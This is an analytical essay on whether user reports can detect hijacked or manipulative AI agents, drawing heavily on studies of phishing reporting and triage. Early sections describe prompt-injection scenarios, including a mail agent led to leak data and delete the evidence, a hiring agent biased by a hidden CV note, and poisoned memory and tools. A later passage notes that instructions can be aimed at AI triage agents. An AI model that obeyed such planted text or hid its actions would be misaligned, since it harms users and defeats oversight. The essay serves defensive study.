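# Can user reports reliably detect compromised or manipulative AI agents?

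## What a user report must do to count as detection

User reporting is a security practice in which the people who use a computer system tell those who run or protect it that something looks wrong. It is most familiar as a defence against phishing, in which fraudulent emails imitate a bank, a colleague or a supplier to get the recipient to give away a password or open a harmful file. Many organisations put a report button in their staff's email program, and some send harmless fake phishing emails (simulated phishing) to learn who presses it.

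The same people now work with AI agents, and an organisation could ask them to report a suspicious agent much as they report a suspicious email. Others have already suggested parts of this idea. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends that organisations systematically collect and review complaints from users who feel manipulated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts users among those responsible for the security of agents, alongside the developers, the companies that deploy them and the makers of their tools. Whether users' reports would catch a misbehaving agent depends on what an agent is and how one goes wrong.

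### How an outsider compromises an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, adds that an agent makes plans, adapts over several uncertain steps and works "with little to no human oversight". *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent as running in a loop in which it observes its surroundings, decides what to do next, does it, and observes again. In one turn of the loop, the agent might run a command on the user's computer, rewrite a file or send a request to a website. A user can ignore a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but an agent's error may be an email it has already sent.

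An outsider compromises an agent by tampering with what it reads, remembers or uses. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) sort attacks along these lines and give two examples. In one, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV biases a hiring agent's choice of candidate. In the other, a malicious email causes a mail agent to send out private data and then delete the evidence.

Both are cases of prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent and can simply plant the text in a web page, email or document that the agent will fetch during legitimate work. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority. A web page's author is entitled to decide what the page contains but not to redefine the task of an agent that visits it,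 and the model can fail to make that distinction when it processes the text.

"Hidden instructions" may be too narrow a description, however. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the agent should act on it unless the claim of approval is false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every attack that relies on such a false claim without also blocking some legitimate requests. If they are right, some attacks will get past the technical filters, which is one reason to want users as a second line of detection. But a user who looks for strange text may find none, because the only thing wrong with the email is a false statement. To detect it, the user would have to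 ask the head of department.

Poisoned memory works more slowly. Many agents keep notes or documents from one task to the next. If an attacker adds a false record, the agent may later retrieve it and trust it, so the user sees the symptom long after the attack. An attacker can also tamper with a tool by changing its code, the written description the agent uses to learn what the tool does, or the values the agent passes to it. The agent may then reason well and still do the wrong thing.

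### How a manipulative agent differs

A manipulative agent steers its user by means the user would object to if they saw them, whether or not an outsider has interfered with the agent. The difficulty is telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish the two by whether they rely on the other person's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that the person can weigh, and succeeds only if the person finds them convincing. Manipulation bypasses that reasoning by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one type of manipulation.

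Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. In their account, manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's capacity to decide, but it causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that hurts them. A failed attempt therefore still counts as manipulation. Failed attempts may well be the most likely to be reported, since a user who resisted the pressure probably felt it.

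An AI agent can be manipulative without an intruder having compromised it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, judges influence by whose interests it serves. It notes that manipulation can enter at the design stage, when a team sets out to maximise engagement or compliance. Someone who investigates a complaint about such a system by looking for signs of a break-in will find a product working as designed.

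An agent can be compromised without being manipulative, as when the mail agent quietly copies out data without needing to change anyone's mind. It can also be both. The hiring agent, for example, might defend the planted candidate with reasons chosen to flatter the manager. For reporting, the difference is mainly where the evidence is. Data theft leaves evidence, if any, in a log or sent-mail folder that the user may never open. Manipulation happens in the conversation, where the user can see it, but it has distorted the judgement the user needs to recognise it. The most dangerous forms of manipulation, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), work without the target fully realising how or why.

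### What the user gets to see

Someone who receives a phishing email did not ask for it, and can judge it by the sender's address, the link and the wording. A user who has handed a task to an agent behaves more like a manager and sees mostly the result. Li and colleagues describe this as a change from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" In their experiment with nine staged attacks, fewer than one participant in ten noticed anything.

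An agent could show its user more by asking for approval before it acts. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, does this by default before it runs a command or changes a file. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's study of usage, as summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users shift towards approving actions automatically. They also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, so they have not stopped watching altogether. However, a user who stops the agent, corrects it and carries on may have detected an attack without reporting it.

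### From trace to action

A user report protects people only if every step in a sequence succeeds. The fault must leave a trace that the user can see. The user must notice the trace, judge that it is wrong rather than just odd, and bother to report it. Then somebody must check the report, recognise the fault and act while it can still help.

The mail agent deletes the evidence, so the user has nothing to notice and the chain breaks at the first step. The hiring agent leaves a trace, a ranked list with a weak candidate at the top, but to notice it the manager would have to reread the CVs, which is the work they delegated. Even then, the manager might conclude that the agent made a poor choice and fix the list by hand instead of reporting it.

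Because each step depends on the one before, the probabilities multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of attacks leave a visible trace, half of users notice the trace, half of those judge it to be wrong, and a third of those send a report. The chance that a given user reports a given attack is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × ⅓, or 5%. A more convenient report button could raise this to at most 15%, because in the other 85% of cases the user has no suspicion to report.

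Four terms describe how well the whole arrangement performs:

- **Recall** is the share of real cases that get reported.
- **Precision** is the share of reports that concern a real case.
- The **base rate** is how common real cases are among everything users see.
- **Time to first report** runs from the moment the fault first affects a user to the moment the first report of it arrives.

### The chance of at least one report

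A single report can be enough to start an investigation, so a low rate of reporting per person need not be fatal. Let r be the chance that any one user reports the fault, and let N users meet it. Each stays silent with probability 1 − r. If they act independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − r)^N, and so

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

With r at 5%, the chance of at least one report is 92% with 50 users and 5% with one. Phishing campaigns often send much the same email to many people, so organisations can get useful warnings even when most recipients report nothing.

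How far agents share this advantage depends on the attack. A tampered tool or manipulative behavior designed into the agent may reach every user, in which case N is large, while an instruction injected into one person's inbox reaches only that person.

The assumption of independence also overstates the chance of detection. In the invented example, 40% of attacks leave no visible trace. If those attacks are invisible to everyone, none of the 50 users can notice them. Each user has about an 8% chance of reporting any of the other 60%, so at least one report is nearly certain for those attacks. The overall chance of a report is then 59%, well below the 92% calculated by assuming independence. Adding users can't raise it above 60%, because extra users only make up for inattention.

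### Why rare events yield mostly false reports

People also report harmless things, usually by honest mistake. Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the share of harmless cases that users report anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning back from evidence to cause, gives

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

Suppose a company's staff run 100,000 sessions with an agent, and an attacker has compromised one in 10,000 of them, or ten sessions. Users report half of the compromised sessions, which is a generous assumption, and one in 200 of the harmless ones. The security team receives five real reports and about 500 false ones, a precision of 1%. If users reported all ten compromised sessions, precision would rise to 2%. If they still reported only five but made a tenth as many false reports, it would rise to 9%.

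The same imbalance is well known in intrusion detection, the automatic scanning of computer activity for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000, with every intrusion still caught, reduces it to around 2%. Axelsson thought nobody would care about alarms that were so rarely correct. Research on operators of power stations and mills suggested to Axelsson that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

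False alarms remain a problem after two decades of work. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had a false-alarm rate of around one in a hundred. Users may do much better, since they can ignore much that a program would flag and can explain what looked wrong. But if compromised agents are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false reports than true ones.

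The base rate for agents is uncertain. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking based only on recorded incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. But attacks that nobody notices don't reach one either, so the incident count can't distinguish attacks that were stopped from attacks that were missed.

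### A standard for dependability

Most of the requirements that designers long ago set for intrusion detectors also apply to people. *RE: IDS Requirements* (Zurutuza, 2004), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the version by Hervé Debar, Marc Dacier and Andreas Wespi of IBM Research. They ask for accuracy, meaning few false alarms; completeness, meaning no missed attacks; enough processing speed to keep up; timeliness, which includes the time people need to react; and resistance to attacks on the detector itself, especially denial of service, which makes a system unavailable to its users. They add that completeness is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody has a full list of the attacks that took place. Simulated phishing avoids this problem because the organisation knows how many fake messages it sent. To measure completeness for reports about agents, someone has to stage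 the faults.

Adapted to user reports, the standard for dependable detection is that reports catch most cases early enough to matter, create a manageable checking workload, and cannot easily be used against the system they are meant to protect. Because the standard counts cases, one report per case is enough. A report is early enough if it arrives before the harm is complete or irreversible, which may leave only seconds when an agent sends data out in a single message. The workload is manageable if staff can properly examine every report that might be real, without getting into the habit of clearing reports unchecked.

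The demand about turning the detector against its own system has a precedent in burglar alarms. Axelsson repeats security lore from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms will be slack about a real one. An attacker who can send user reports could likewise send false ones until the people who check them become careless. And if a report is enough to suspend an agent automatically, an attacker can use a false report to take the agent away from everyone who depends on it, without having to compromise it.

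## How often, how fast and how accurately people report phishing

Phishing is a good test of user reporting because researchers have studied how thousands of employees report it during ordinary work. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed a company with more than 56,000 staff in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails, at random intervals, to each of 14,733 employees. The emails imitated generic phishing emails, such as a prompt to check a password or a parcel note with an attachment.

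The company added a report button to Outlook, its email program, for the participants and 6,300 other employees, about 21,000 people in all. A checkbox let them say that they had already clicked the link or opened the file. The company also randomly assigned whether each participant's simulated emails carried a warning banner, whether participants who fell for one saw a training page, and what feedback each participant got on their reports.

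### How many recipients report

Participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or 9.4%. The rate depended heavily on the job. Office workers who used computers every day, such as those in IT, marketing or accounting, reported 22% of the simulated emails they received. People who rarely needed a computer, such as team leaders of field workers, reported 10.2%, and branch staff who mostly worked in one specialised program reported 7.6%. The branch staff also clicked on more phishing links than the other groups, so an attacker who targeted them would have had the best chance of success and the lowest risk of being reported.

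The reporting rate also depended on the email. Staff sent 2,538 reports of the most-reported simulation (about 17% of recipients) and 832 of the least-reported (about 6%).

Over the 15 months, only 4,260 participants (29%) used the button to report any email, real or simulated, while 4,729 (32%) clicked on at least one simulated phish. About 85% of the simulated emails drew neither a click nor a report. Some recipients presumably recognized the phish and deleted it, and others never opened it, but the company kept no record of who opened what. Their silence did no direct harm, because a phishing email only works if the victim acts on it. A hijacked agent can act without its user clicking on anything, so failing to report one is more harmful.

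Even the 9.4% may overstate how often people report real phishing. Two-thirds of the participants saw a warning banner on every simulated email, but the company did not put these banners on real emails that its filter had found suspicious but let through. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned to associate the banner with exercises. They raise this as a problem for the click rates, but it could also have raised the reporting rate, since people who recognised an exercise could report it.

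Elsewhere, reporting rates look lower in ordinary times and much higher just after training. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), the US telecoms company's annual review of security incidents, pools phishing simulations from many organisations. It compares employees trained in the previous 30 days (36,325 campaigns) with the rest (68,492 campaigns). Recently trained users reported the emails at a rate of about 21%, against a baseline of 5%, according to figures quoted by DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributed data to the report.

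A fourfold difference in reporting is large, but nobody assigned the training at random. Organisations that trained their staff last month may already have taken reporting more seriously, and employees who have just been taught about fake emails are probably expecting one. Verizon also found that training reduced clicks by only 5% in relative terms, and the drop should have been much larger if training had made people much better at recognising phishing. Training seems instead to have made people more likely to report suspicions they already had, which would mainly help organisations whose staff notice phishing but don't report it.

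The social engineering chapter of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) gives no newer reporting rate, only click rates. The median was 1.4% for simulated phishing by email and about 2% for simulations by phone or text message, the latter from just 35 campaigns. A report button in the email program doesn't cover phone calls, and 41% of the social engineering breaches in the chapter involved some channel other than email alone.

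Older tests found lower reporting rates. *From Victims to Defenders* (Sun, Kokulu and colleagues) cites one in which 93% of employees failed to report a phishing email aimed at their company. In another, 95% of phishing emails were still unreported a week after employees had finished awareness training, which is no better than Verizon's baseline. This may be because teaching people to recognise phishing doesn't necessarily teach them to report it, whereas the training Verizon credits covers how to report.

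### How soon the first report arrives

Reports of the simulated emails came in quickly at the company that Lain and colleagues studied. About 10% of the reports arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Office workers reported 22% of the emails, so at this speed only about 2% of recipients in that group would have reported within 5 minutes.

The company never sent thousands of copies at once, so Lain and colleagues estimated how quickly employees would report a mass campaign. For an attack on 100 employees, they expected between 8 and 25 reports, including one within 5 minutes "with high probability". The formula for at least one report supports the 5-minute estimate for office workers but not for branch staff. The chance of a report within 5 minutes is about 89% with 100 office workers and about 53% with 100 branch staff, though the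 chance for branch staff rises to about 90% after half an hour.

A report within half an hour is often soon enough for a mass phishing campaign, because the security team can still block the link and warn people who haven't opened the email. *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, by Burda, Allodi and colleagues, cites research showing that many victims succumb in the first few hours, so a report that early can still protect some of them. The public is slower to react. Sun and colleagues cite a finding that a typical phishing website receives 27 visits before anyone reports it. Even the fastest of these reports would come too late to stop an agent that leaks data in seconds.

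People who fall for a phishing attack rarely report it. Lain and colleagues looked at participants who had entered a password or enabled an attachment's macros (small programs that can install malware) and who saw no training page telling them about the trick. Only 6% reported the email immediately afterwards, and nearly all of them ticked the box to say that they had opened the link or file. But in 13% of all reports of simulated emails, users ticked this box without having clicked a link or opened an attachment, so a security team that relied on it would have investigated some incidents that never happened.

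Reporting also held up over time. Lain and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue in 15 months, and the number of daily reports rose when the company released two new simulations in August 2020. But three in five of all reports concerned the company's own simulations, so employees kept seeing new examples of what they were supposed to catch. The study doesn't show whether people would stay as alert with nothing to find for a year, which may be the relevant question for agents.

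### What the accuracy figures count

Lain and colleagues put the average accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if reports of spam also count as correct. The 68% figure does not necessarily mean that two in three reports exposed a real attack.

Staff sent 7,191 reports about emails that were not simulations. Of those emails, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves only 1,289, or about 18%, that were malicious. Counting the 11,035 reports of simulations as correct too gives 12,324 correct reports out of 18,226, which matches the 68% figure. (Both the 18% and this reconstruction are calculated from the published totals.) Reporting a simulation is good practice for the employee, but the security team learns nothing about attackers from it.

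A second large data set shows the same thing from another angle. Doing, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank*, analysed 50,000 emails that employees of a bank with some 60,000 staff had reported between January 2022 and the start of April 2023. An outside company had sorted the reports into five classes:

- **No threat detected:** 34.8%. These emails were harmless.
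- **Malicious:** 26.1%.
- **Simulation:** 23.4%.
- **Do not engage:** 13.3%. These carried no direct threat, but the sender's motives looked illegitimate.
- **Further investigation required:** 2.5%. These reports lacked the information needed to classify them.

By Doing and colleagues' definition, reports went into the last class mainly because people had sent them incorrectly, for example without the suspicious email attached. That makes less likely their suggestion that the class contains threats that users caught and the technology missed. There may be a few, but we can't tell how many from this class.

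Burda and colleagues studied a third case, a technical university in Europe where 1,460 people reported 8,369 emails over 766 days. They picked 20 reporters at random and checked by hand 131 emails that those people had reported. Of these, 89 (68%) were phishing, 28 were spam and 14 were legitimate. The company's headline accuracy was also 68%, but that figure counted simulations as successes.

The table compares the company, the university and the bank. The company's 68% and 79% are published figures, and the rest are calculated from published counts or percentages. "Dubious" means spam at the company and the university, and the "do not engage" class at the bank, so these categories match only roughly.

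| What counts as a correct report | Company | Bank | University sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails, leaving simulations out | 18% | 34% | 68% |
| Malicious or dubious emails, leaving simulations out | 51% | 51% | 89% |
| Malicious emails and simulations | 68% | 50% | – |
| Malicious or dubious emails and simulations | 79% | 63% | – |

The company's staff look much worse than the bank's or clearly better, depending on the row. Counting simulations raises the company's accuracy so much because they made up about 60% of its reports, against 23% at the bank. An organisation could therefore raise its published accuracy by sending more simulations. The top row is the one to use for estimating how many reports will lead to an attacker, though even there the range is wide. In a sample of user reports from Microsoft, the malicious share was lower still, at 11.8%.

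Some of that range probably comes from the filters. Staff see only the email that gets past automatic screening, and the precision of their reports depends on how common real attacks are in that email. Suppose, with invented figures, that people report one phishing email in ten and one harmless email in 10,000. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, half of their reports will be right. If the organisation then buys a better filter that removes nine-tenths of the remaining phishing, only 9% of their reports will be right, even though their reporting habits haven't changed. Low precision may therefore be the result of a good filter rather than poor judgement by staff.

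Staff at the university may also have reported emails only when they were fairly sure, because they had to forward them to a shared inbox, which is more trouble than pressing a button. The university sample was also small, and it was drawn by selecting people at random rather than reports. These results are not enough to conclude that university staff report phishing more accurately than bank staff.

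At the company, a commercial security appliance judged whether each reported email was malicious, examining it more thoroughly than the first filter had, for instance by following its links. IT staff reviewed only 689 of the 7,191 reports that did not concern simulations, and they overturned the appliance's verdict in 50 of them. If a user reported an attack that fooled the appliance and nobody reviewed it, the report is counted as wrong, even though the purpose of asking people is to catch what machines miss.

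### What the reports found

The same appliance kept the workload small. Administrators had to decide on about 1.5 reports a day, which Lain and colleagues reasonably call acceptable for a system that served over 21,000 people. They also suggest encouraging employees to report whenever they are in doubt, because the appliance could discard the obvious mistakes. This advice depends on automatic checking. Without it, administrators would have had to review all 7,191 reports, nearly 16 a day, and most were of emails that were harmless or merely annoying.

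In return, the company learned of attacks it had missed. During the last five months, staff sent 918 reports of real phishing emails. The company searched its incoming mail for similar messages up to 20 days apart and matched the reports to 252 large campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails, and to 1,534 emails with malware attached. These emails had slipped past the first filter or resembled ones that had. Lain and colleagues argue that user reports would have revealed the campaigns soon after they began.

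This analysis was retrospective, so it does not show that the company actually stopped 252 campaigns. The search also began from reports, so it could not count the campaigns that nobody reported. The figures show that employees can find a useful number of real attacks that a filter has missed, but not what share of all attacks they found. Simulations give a measure of recall and real emails give a measure of precision, but neither study has both for the same set of emails.

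### Alert employees also report harmless emails

An organisation that asks for more reports will get more of both kinds. Nearly everybody at the bank took an online course in February 2022, and the number of different harmless emails that people reported peaked during the course. In November the bank sent simulated phishing to about half its employees over two weeks. Reports of harmless emails appeared to rise during and after those weeks, but reports of malicious ones did not.

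This evidence is limited, as Doing and colleagues say. There was no comparison group, and other events also affected reporting. In mid-December, for instance, reports of harmless emails jumped because of one genuine message that gave staff 60 minutes to change their expired passwords. Reporting it was understandable, and the best-trained employees may have been the quickest to do so.

The password message was not unusual. Doing and colleagues compared the contents of reported emails and found time pressure in 80% of the harmless ones and 72% of the malicious ones. Features they class as link manipulation, which the course had taught staff to look for, appeared in 93% of the harmless emails and 65% of the malicious ones. The usual warning signs therefore can't separate reports of malicious emails from reports of harmless ones. The figures cover only emails that people chose to report, so they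 don't mean that harmless emails in general show more warning signs than phishing. Doing and colleagues conclude that no amount of teaching will get people to report only malicious emails, and that an organisation should plan to receive reports of all sorts of suspicious emails.

A large number of reports about one email doesn't prove that the email is malicious either. Many people reported the password message because many people received it and it looked odd. Users could likewise send many reports about an agent if a company changes how the agent behaves without telling them.

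False reports also inconvenience the people who make them. At the bank, reporting an email moves it straight to the deleted folder. If it turns out to be genuine, the employee has to retrieve it, and whatever it asked for has been delayed. Doing and colleagues therefore recommend checking reports quickly, so that people who were being careful can get back to work. The equivalent for agents would be having to stop a half-finished task until somebody has looked at it, which could be much more annoying than a missing email.

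### Why people stay silent

Failure to recognise phishing only partly explains why people don't report it. Sun and colleagues gave 89 people recruited online a scenario in which they had received a phishing message impersonating a well-known company, and asked them to find out where to report it. Participants knew from the start that the message was fraudulent, but 15 still decided not to report it. Of the 74 who tried, 62 found somewhere to send the report.

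Among those who gave reasons for not reporting, 46% mentioned the effort and 38% doubted that reporting would achieve anything. These percentages seem to be based on about 13 people, so the order of the reasons means little. More participants would not report to the impersonated company. Over half of them doubted that doing so would help, including 36% who said the company could do nothing. About 21% considered the company another victim and saw no point in complaining to it.

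Sun and colleagues built 646 harmless imitation phishing sites and reported them to see what would happen. Only 13.9% ended up on Google's blocklist, which several major browsers use to warn their users, and nobody visited 28.5% of them. Of the sites reported by text message to 7726, the US number for reporting spam, 73% reached the blocklist, compared with 3.3% of those reported to companies by email and none of those submitted through online forms. About half of the companies with an email address for reports replied, mostly with automatic messages, and none said that a site had been blocked or taken down.

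The blocklist slightly understates the response, since some companies or their security contractors contacted the firm hosting the sites. A company might also reasonably wait for a second report before acting. Even so, people who didn't report because they thought it was a waste of time had some reason to think so.

This was the public reporting system, where the advice can be confusing. Some official pages recommended an address that had closed in 2019. Reporting is easier for an employee with a report button and an in-house IT department. The button removes most of the effort, but it doesn't address the suspicion that nobody acts on reports.

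Burda and colleagues interviewed 49 employees of the university who had each made at least five reports. The most common motives for reporting were to protect colleagues (mentioned by 34) and to help the university or its IT department (29). Others mentioned duty, annoyance, or wanting to hit back at the attackers. Six employees reported emails because they weren't sure about them and wanted somebody to check. Treating such a report as a mistake when the email proves harmless would misread why they sent it.

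When people report phishing to protect others, they can leave obvious attacks unreported. Burda and colleagues showed the interviewees four phishing emails and asked which they would be most likely to report. They most often chose a convincing one that mentioned the university by name and recent cyberattacks. Participants often ranked crude emails lower because they thought no colleague would fall for them. One said of three of the emails that "it's really clear that it's phishing". Another described asking colleagues about a suspicious email and hearing that they had received it too and that it should go in the bin. They had all noticed the attack, but apparently none of them felt the need to report it.

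So people may fail to report a phishing email either because it is too obvious to bother with or because it is convincing enough to escape their notice. Burda and colleagues cite earlier work in which highly believable phishing drew fewer reports than generic phishing because fewer people detected it. They classed 57% of the emails in the university's reporting inbox as unconvincing in both content and technique, so many people do report obvious attacks. But the interviews provide little evidence about people who never report, since none of them took part.

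### Whether feedback keeps people reporting

Doubt about the outcome may put people off reporting, so Lain and colleagues tested whether telling them the outcome helps. Half of the participants always learned the result of their report, while the other half heard back only when they had wrongly reported a legitimate email. People who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more emails than those who did not, a statistically significant difference.

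The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Lain and colleagues moved people who had only ever reported legitimate emails from the confirmed group to the comparison group. This put some less successful reporters in the comparison group before feedback could have affected them. The two groups stayed close in size, at 2,046 and 2,201, so probably few people moved. Second, the comparison group received only negative feedback, rather than none. Part of the gap may therefore come from discouragement in that group rather than encouragement in the other, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

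Either way, an organisation should avoid replying only to mistaken reports, even though people who report a genuine email need to know that they can answer it and people who report phishing need nothing further. Doing and colleagues add that even a system that answers everyone will regularly tell careful people they were wrong, because more than a third of reports at the bank concerned harmless emails. They suggest that the reply should also say that the email did look suspicious and that the person should report the next one.

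The bank sent everyone quick confirmation, and about 500 different people reported each week. That is under 1% of the staff, but a few hundred of each week's reporters were reporting for the first time in the study. The university also told people what it had found and what it had done about it. Neither case has a comparison without feedback, so both are consistent with the finding of Lain and colleagues but add little to it.

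Security teams will find it harder to answer reports about agents than reports about phishing. They can usually tell someone within hours whether a link was malicious. If an employee reports that an agent seemed to be pushing a particular supplier, the team may take weeks to reach a verdict, or never reach one.

### Why the number of recipients matters so much

These reporting rates would all be unimpressive if each email went to only one person. The table uses the formula for the chance of at least one report, with the two rates from Verizon's 2025 figures.

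| Recipients of the same message | Each reports with 5% probability | Each reports with 21% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21% |
| 10 | 40% | 91% |
| 100 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

With 100 recipients, recent training makes almost no difference because somebody will report the email either way. The campaigns that Lain and colleagues matched to real reports averaged 114 emails each, which helps to explain how a workforce in which 71% of participants never reported anything could still find so many of them. Training matters most in the middle row, where it changes the likely outcome from no report to at least one. With a single recipient, training quadruples the chance of a report, but the attack still goes unreported about four times out of five. An instruction planted in one user's inbox to hijack an agent belongs in this single-recipient row.

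The formula assumes that recipients act independently, but not that they are all equally likely to report. If an email goes to randomly chosen staff, the chance of at least one report is the same whether everyone reports at the average rate or a few people do most of the reporting. But an attacker who chooses the recipients can target people who rarely report. Ten office workers at the company, each reporting 22% of simulated emails, would have produced at least one report 92% of the time. Ten branch staff, each reporting 7.6%, would have done so 55% of the time.

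Differences between emails reduce reliability more, because they affect every recipient at once. The chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen participants reports the email is 85% for the company's most-reported simulation and 44% for its least-reported. All eight simulations imitated mass-market phishing. The company had also planned one in which the sender posed as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused too much confusion among staff. There are therefore no reporting figures for the simulation closest to a targeted attack.

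## What it costs to check user reports

An email that reaches 100 people will almost certainly draw at least one report and may draw twenty. Other employees will report newsletters, invoices and genuine notices from their own IT department. Somebody has to triage all of these reports, deciding which are real and which need action first. The work is split among help desks, mail administrators, security analysts and the employees who sent the reports, so no single budget shows its full cost.

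The most detailed independent account is *A Case Study of Phishing Incident Response in an Educational Organization* (Althobaiti, Jenkins and Vaniea, 2021), which describes how IT teams handle phishing reports at a British university with about 40,000 students and 15,000 staff. One of the researchers sat with the help desk for a day or two each week over two months and interviewed members of six other teams.

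### Grouping duplicates

In 2019 the help desk dealt with between 2 and 170 phishing-related calls, emails and visits a day. When several reports with similar subject lines arrive close together, staff treat them as one campaign. They pass one report to the teams that run the mail system, wait about half an hour for the flow to slow, and then close the rest in bulk with a standard reply. The mail administrators like this arrangement, and one said they only need to be told once.

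Grouping reports by campaign saves a lot of labour but can lose details, because staff read only the first few reports and assume the rest are the same. One user noticed that the attacker had switched to a different address, information the mail teams could have used. Another asked whether to tell the police about an extortion threat and got the standard reply about phishing.

Requiring at least two reports before escalating also makes rare attacks easier to miss. In one month, the university received reports of 21 campaigns from at least two people each, and of 40 emails from only one person each. Under its usual rule, the help desk would have escalated the 21 and closed the 40. Staff can make exceptions, and one staff member looked into a lone report of an email impersonating a head of department. A search showed that about a hundred people had received it. That discovery depended on the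 staff member finding the email unusually convincing.

An attacker who hijacks an AI agent by planting an instruction in one user's inbox would also produce only one report. Counting reports is therefore a poor way to prioritize reports about agents, though it is reasonable for mass phishing.

### A first automatic verdict

Many organisations use software to check reports before a person does. When an employee presses the report button in Outlook, Microsoft's security product can start an automatic investigation. According to Microsoft, this checks who sent the email, whether other copies arrived and whether it resembles a known campaign. The software closes reports that need no action and, for the others, recommends steps for staff to approve. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, an appliance with a similar role left administrators with only about 1.5 reports a day to decide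 on.

In 2025 Microsoft added an AI agent that checks reported emails, the Phishing Triage Agent, since renamed the Security Alert Triage Agent. It reads the email, opens links and files in a safe environment, and gives a verdict with reasons. It closes the report if it classifies the email as harmless and otherwise leaves the case open for an analyst. Microsoft meters the agent's use, so the organisation pays for computing capacity instead of some of its analysts' time.

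Software can also shorten the queue by raising the threshold for human review. *Automatically triage phish submissions in Microsoft Defender for Office 365* (Hohayaty, 2021) describes how Microsoft's own security team, which received thousands of reports a day, cut its caseload by more than 40%. Over 60% of its cases in 2020 had turned out to be benign. The team achieved the reduction partly by asking analysts to act only on malware and high-confidence phishing, which meant leaving milder threats alone.

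A triage agent may close a report of a real attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a language model on simulated security alerts. The model removed 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks it received. The alerts came from automatic detectors, so these rates may not apply to user reports. A triage agent also has to read text that an attacker wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. An attacker could write an email that targets the employee and also includes instructions for the agent that will assess the employee's report.

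### Human review

Estimates of the time a person needs to check one report range from about 5 minutes to half an hour. Microsoft, which sells a product meant to solve this problem, says that each alert may need "up to 30 minutes" of manual triage. The university's help desk aimed to spend less than 15 minutes on most calls of any kind, and a phishing call took around 5 minutes when staff wrote the reply themselves.

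A survey figure falls nearer the top of this range. IT Brief reports that 128 IT and security professionals surveyed for Osterman Research's *The (Higher) Business Cost of Phishing* (2026) put the average at 23.2 minutes and $27.51 per phishing email, down from 27.5 minutes and $31.32 in 2022. An email security company commissioned the survey. The figures cover the whole job of dealing with a phishing email, and clearing a harmless email should usually be quicker.

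Microsoft's experience suggests that half an hour per report is not typical. Hohayaty puts the savings from an early round of the caseload reduction at "thousands of dollars" a month. If the team had received only 1,000 reports a day and spent 30 minutes on each, a 40% cut would have saved 200 hours a day, which is worth far more than that. Savings that small would fit with 30 minutes per case only if software and grouping had already reduced thousands of reports to far fewer cases.

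The company also often claims that most reports are harmless. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on its security blog, puts false positives at more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations but gives no data. This is close to the 88% in Microsoft's own sample, but at the bank in the previous section, only about two-thirds of reports were about something other than a malicious email, excluding reports of simulations. An organisation that plans its staffing around 90% could be far off, and would do better to measure its own rate for a month.

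### The reply, and the email held back

Reporters want to know whether the email was dangerous and whether they need to do anything. The university's help desk has a small set of prepared replies that the security team helped write. Microsoft's product can send the reporter a notification based on the automatic verdict. Either method costs almost nothing per report, but neither can answer questions that the templates don't cover.

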